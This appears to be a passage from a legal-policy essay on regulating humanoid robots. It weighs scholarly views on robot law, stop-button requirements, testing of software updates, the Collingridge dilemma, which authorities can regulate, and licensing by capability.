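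Calo argues more broadly that three qualities distinguish robots from earlier technologies. Robots have bodies, so their software can do physical harm. They show "emergence", meaning useful behaviour that nobody could fully predict. People also respond to them as if they were alive. He concludes that robots will require systematic changes to law and legal institutions long before they resemble anything in science fiction.

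Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replies that technologies don't have essential qualities apart from the ways people use them. Thirty years earlier, he points out, making calls outside the home might have seemed essential to a mobile phone, but people now use their phones mainly for other things. Even the importance of physical injury depends partly on existing law. American courts and Congress had restricted liability for many harms caused by digital technology, so a machine that could physically injure someone stood out.

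Balkin accepts that unpredictable behaviour is a real difficulty, which he sums up as "code is lawless". But he thinks the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings, not to find the true nature of robots. He also expects people to substitute robots for humans in some ways and not others, so they might treat the same machine as a carer in one setting and as equipment in another.

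Balkin's warning applies well to the trial clause. According to The Straits Times, Chinese makers sell mainly to researchers, and factories do not yet use humanoids at scale. A statute based on the robots of 2026 could suit their later uses poorly. Still, Calo gives a reason why some law may be needed before those uses settle. A machine whose software can physically injure people calls for precautions, whether or not Balkin would call that quality essential.

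In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart (2016) use the term "Android Fallacy" for the belief that robots are just like people and that humanoid robots differ meaningfully from others. The trial clause makes this mistake in its first three words. An arm that exerts 150 newtons is no more dangerous on a robot with a head than on one without. *I, Robot?* (2024), a chapter in a legal handbook, similarly argues that fiction about human-like machines has distorted much of the debate on legal personality.

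Richards and Smart go slightly too far if their point applies to every kind of rule. A human shape can make people trust a robot too much. That can justify requiring robots to identify themselves or sellers to explain the robots' limits, but not a separate force limit for human-shaped robots.

Leaving the definition to judges would be risky too. Calo's later study, *Robots in American Law*, finds that judges mostly have a poor and increasingly outdated understanding of robots. Judges use "robotic" for people who act mechanically or under someone else's control. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) describes this as a pattern across nearly 60 years of cases. A judge who pictures a machine that only follows orders may look for the person who gave the order, even when the robot learned the movement by itself.

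### What does "can stop" mean?

A court applying the trial clause would have to decide whether "a human" means the owner, a trained operator, or anyone nearby. "Can" might mean that a working button exists, or that somebody has a realistic chance of pressing it in time. A night carer with a button on her tablet may have no such chance while she is helping someone in another room. "Stop" could mean cutting the power or reaching a balanced standstill.

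Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem in cars. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of a "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not driving. While the car drives itself, this person is not responsible for most offences arising from how it drives. The car can demand that the person take over, but must give them enough time to respond.

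This works better than the bare word "can", because the Act links the person's duty to a position, a warning and a period of time. But a robot that has tripped cannot warn its supervisor ten seconds ahead. A statute for humanoids would do better to specify results, such as a maximum stopping distance and no fall onto a person within a marked area, and let engineers decide how much of the response to automate. It would need to specify different results for a robot carrying a box and one carrying a person.

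### Changes after the sale

Updates make it difficult to settle a machine's legal status on the day of sale. In the EU, that status depends on which modifications the maker planned and on the term "self-evolving behaviour", whose meaning is unclear. The FCC's restrictions show a different danger, which is that the law can limit the updates themselves. *准入式贸易管控* (2026), a note by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that robots authorised before the ban can stay on sale, but that the ban limits later changes to them. However, the FCC currently permits a range of software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029.

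If that permission ended while the robots were still in use, a rule against unapproved changes might prevent a maker from correcting a dangerous flaw. The redrafted clause partly avoids this problem by requiring a new test only for updates that raise the robot's force or speed. But an update can make a robot more dangerous without changing either, for instance by making it worse at recognising children.

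Lawmakers could demand proof that the new software is safe, but the safety of a learned controller is hard to prove. Suppose the law allowed one dangerous failure in a million hours, about the level that the industrial robot standard sets for typical high-risk safety functions. A maker would need about three million hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would take just over six months. A maker that changed the controller every month and had to restart the test each time would never finish.

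The self-driving car industry has faced the same difficulty. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Simulation shortens testing, but only if it reproduces the wet floors and unexpected pushes that make real robots fall.

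Engineers can sometimes avoid proving that a whole neural network is safe by adding a simple limiter that overrides it. A short program that caps speed near people is much easier to check than the network. Limiters help less with balance, because blocking a sudden step might cause the fall that the step would have prevented. A statute that required proof of safety would probably keep most two-legged robots out of public places for years, while one that required only the best available technology would let them in and leave their makers to judge what meets that standard.

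### Too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become so common that changing it is slow and expensive.

Humanoids are probably still near the beginning of this process, but late changes would already be expensive. If 100,000 robots, about one year's Chinese output, each needed a €500 part to kneel safely, the parts would cost €50 million, plus the cost of labour and of finding every robot. To include the part from the start, designers would have had to know that kneeling was the right answer.

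Laws that fix technical details early can become outdated, as British road law did. The Locomotive Act 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The rules made some sense for heavy steam engines that frightened horses. Parliament relaxed the flag requirement in 1878 but did not free light motor cars from most of these restrictions until 1896. A clause that lets a robot move faster than 1.5 m/s only while a human can stop it could become just as outdated if sensors became much better than people at preventing accidents.

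Dismissing every early proposal is the opposite mistake, because even a premature law can prompt useful work on standards. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, recalls that "premature" was the European Commission's usual comment on his expert group's advice about internet law. He also calls the articles by Calo and by Richards and Smart premature, though he admires the one by Richards and Smart.

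Supporters of early action often cite the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted for the environment at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports requiring barriers at robot shows before anyone has counted the injuries, since barriers are cheap and a child's death is irreversible. It gives less support to a general ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the principle are self-defeating because precautions carry risks too. For example, banning lifting robots from care homes would protect residents from falling machines but expose carers to back injuries from lifting residents themselves.

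Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For robots, that could mean a short statute with limits that expire or come up for review. Franklin notes that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. Robots are getting faster so quickly that a legislature might want to review its speed limits more often.

### Who has the power to make the rule?

A national parliament may lack the authority to pass the trial clause in the form it wants. EU countries can't block the sale of a machine that complies with the Machinery Regulation, but they can restrict how people use it, as long as they don't require changes to the machine. The Dutch parliament could therefore require a trained supervisor wherever the Rotterdam robot works, but not a special stop button on every robot sold in the Netherlands.

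In the United States, workplace, consumer and communications regulators each cover part of the subject. The FCC can keep a new model off the market, but its authority comes from regulating radio equipment, which has little to do with how hard a robot may push. Han Kun notes that a foreign robot maker seeking an exception must obtain conditional approval from the Department of War. The published definition does not require the department to check whether the robot might fall on people.

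The split between countries may also weaken any one country's rule. A robot built in China might run an American AI model in a Dutch warehouse, with a remote operator in the Philippines. If the operator's country has no rule on training and Dutch courts can't reach the maker, Dutch regulators can act mainly against the importer and the warehouse. Rui Ma of the consultancy Tech Buzz China told AP that American restrictions address the security risks of foreign robots inside the United States, while Chinese restrictions control the transfer of technology abroad. Both countries' trade rules now limit which robots may cross a border, but they don't protect the people near those robots.

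### General law or licences by capability?

The best-known argument against special laws for new technologies comes from the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 compared the law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, he argued, but a lawyer learns more by studying the general rules on property, contracts and injuries than by collecting cases about horses. Likewise, a general duty to operate machines safely would cover all six machines in the test without defining any of them. It would also cover a robot 1 kg under an official weight limit.

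A general duty to take "reasonable care" gives a maker little guidance before the first accident. It works well for forklifts because employers, inspectors and courts have decades of experience with those machines, but they have very little experience with humanoids. A small company could spend too much on the wrong precaution, and a careless one could claim that no accepted standard required it to do more.

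Licensing by capability would provide that guidance. Drone rules already sort machines by weight and impact energy, and the Automated Vehicles Act provides for authorising vehicles before they drive themselves on public roads. A similar scheme for robots could exempt light, slow machines, require an independent test for heavier ones, and impose stricter conditions on those that lift people or perform in public.

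The testing workload would depend on whether the licence covered only each model or every software update as well. According to AP, China has more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. If a laboratory took one month to test a model, ten laboratories could test 400 models in a little over three years. But if each model had a monthly software update that needed its own test, the updates would require 4,800 tests a year, enough to occupy 400 laboratories. A scheme could work only if makers assessed most updates themselves and regulators tested the risky ones and a sample of the rest.

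Licensing would also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the tests, and it would miss dangers that don't depend on a robot's measured capabilities, such as an operator letting children stand beside a kicking robot. These are good reasons to keep the general duty, but they don't show that the duty is enough.

The most workable arrangement would put a general safety duty in the statute and the numerical limits in regulations that ministers can change after public consultation. Weight, top speed and the energy of a fall are suitable triggers for a licence because a laboratory can measure them. Autonomy is a poor trigger because a maker can describe the same robot as autonomous in its advertising and as supervised in its licence application. If the weight limit were 80 kg, some makers would build robots that weigh 79 kg to avoid needing a licence.
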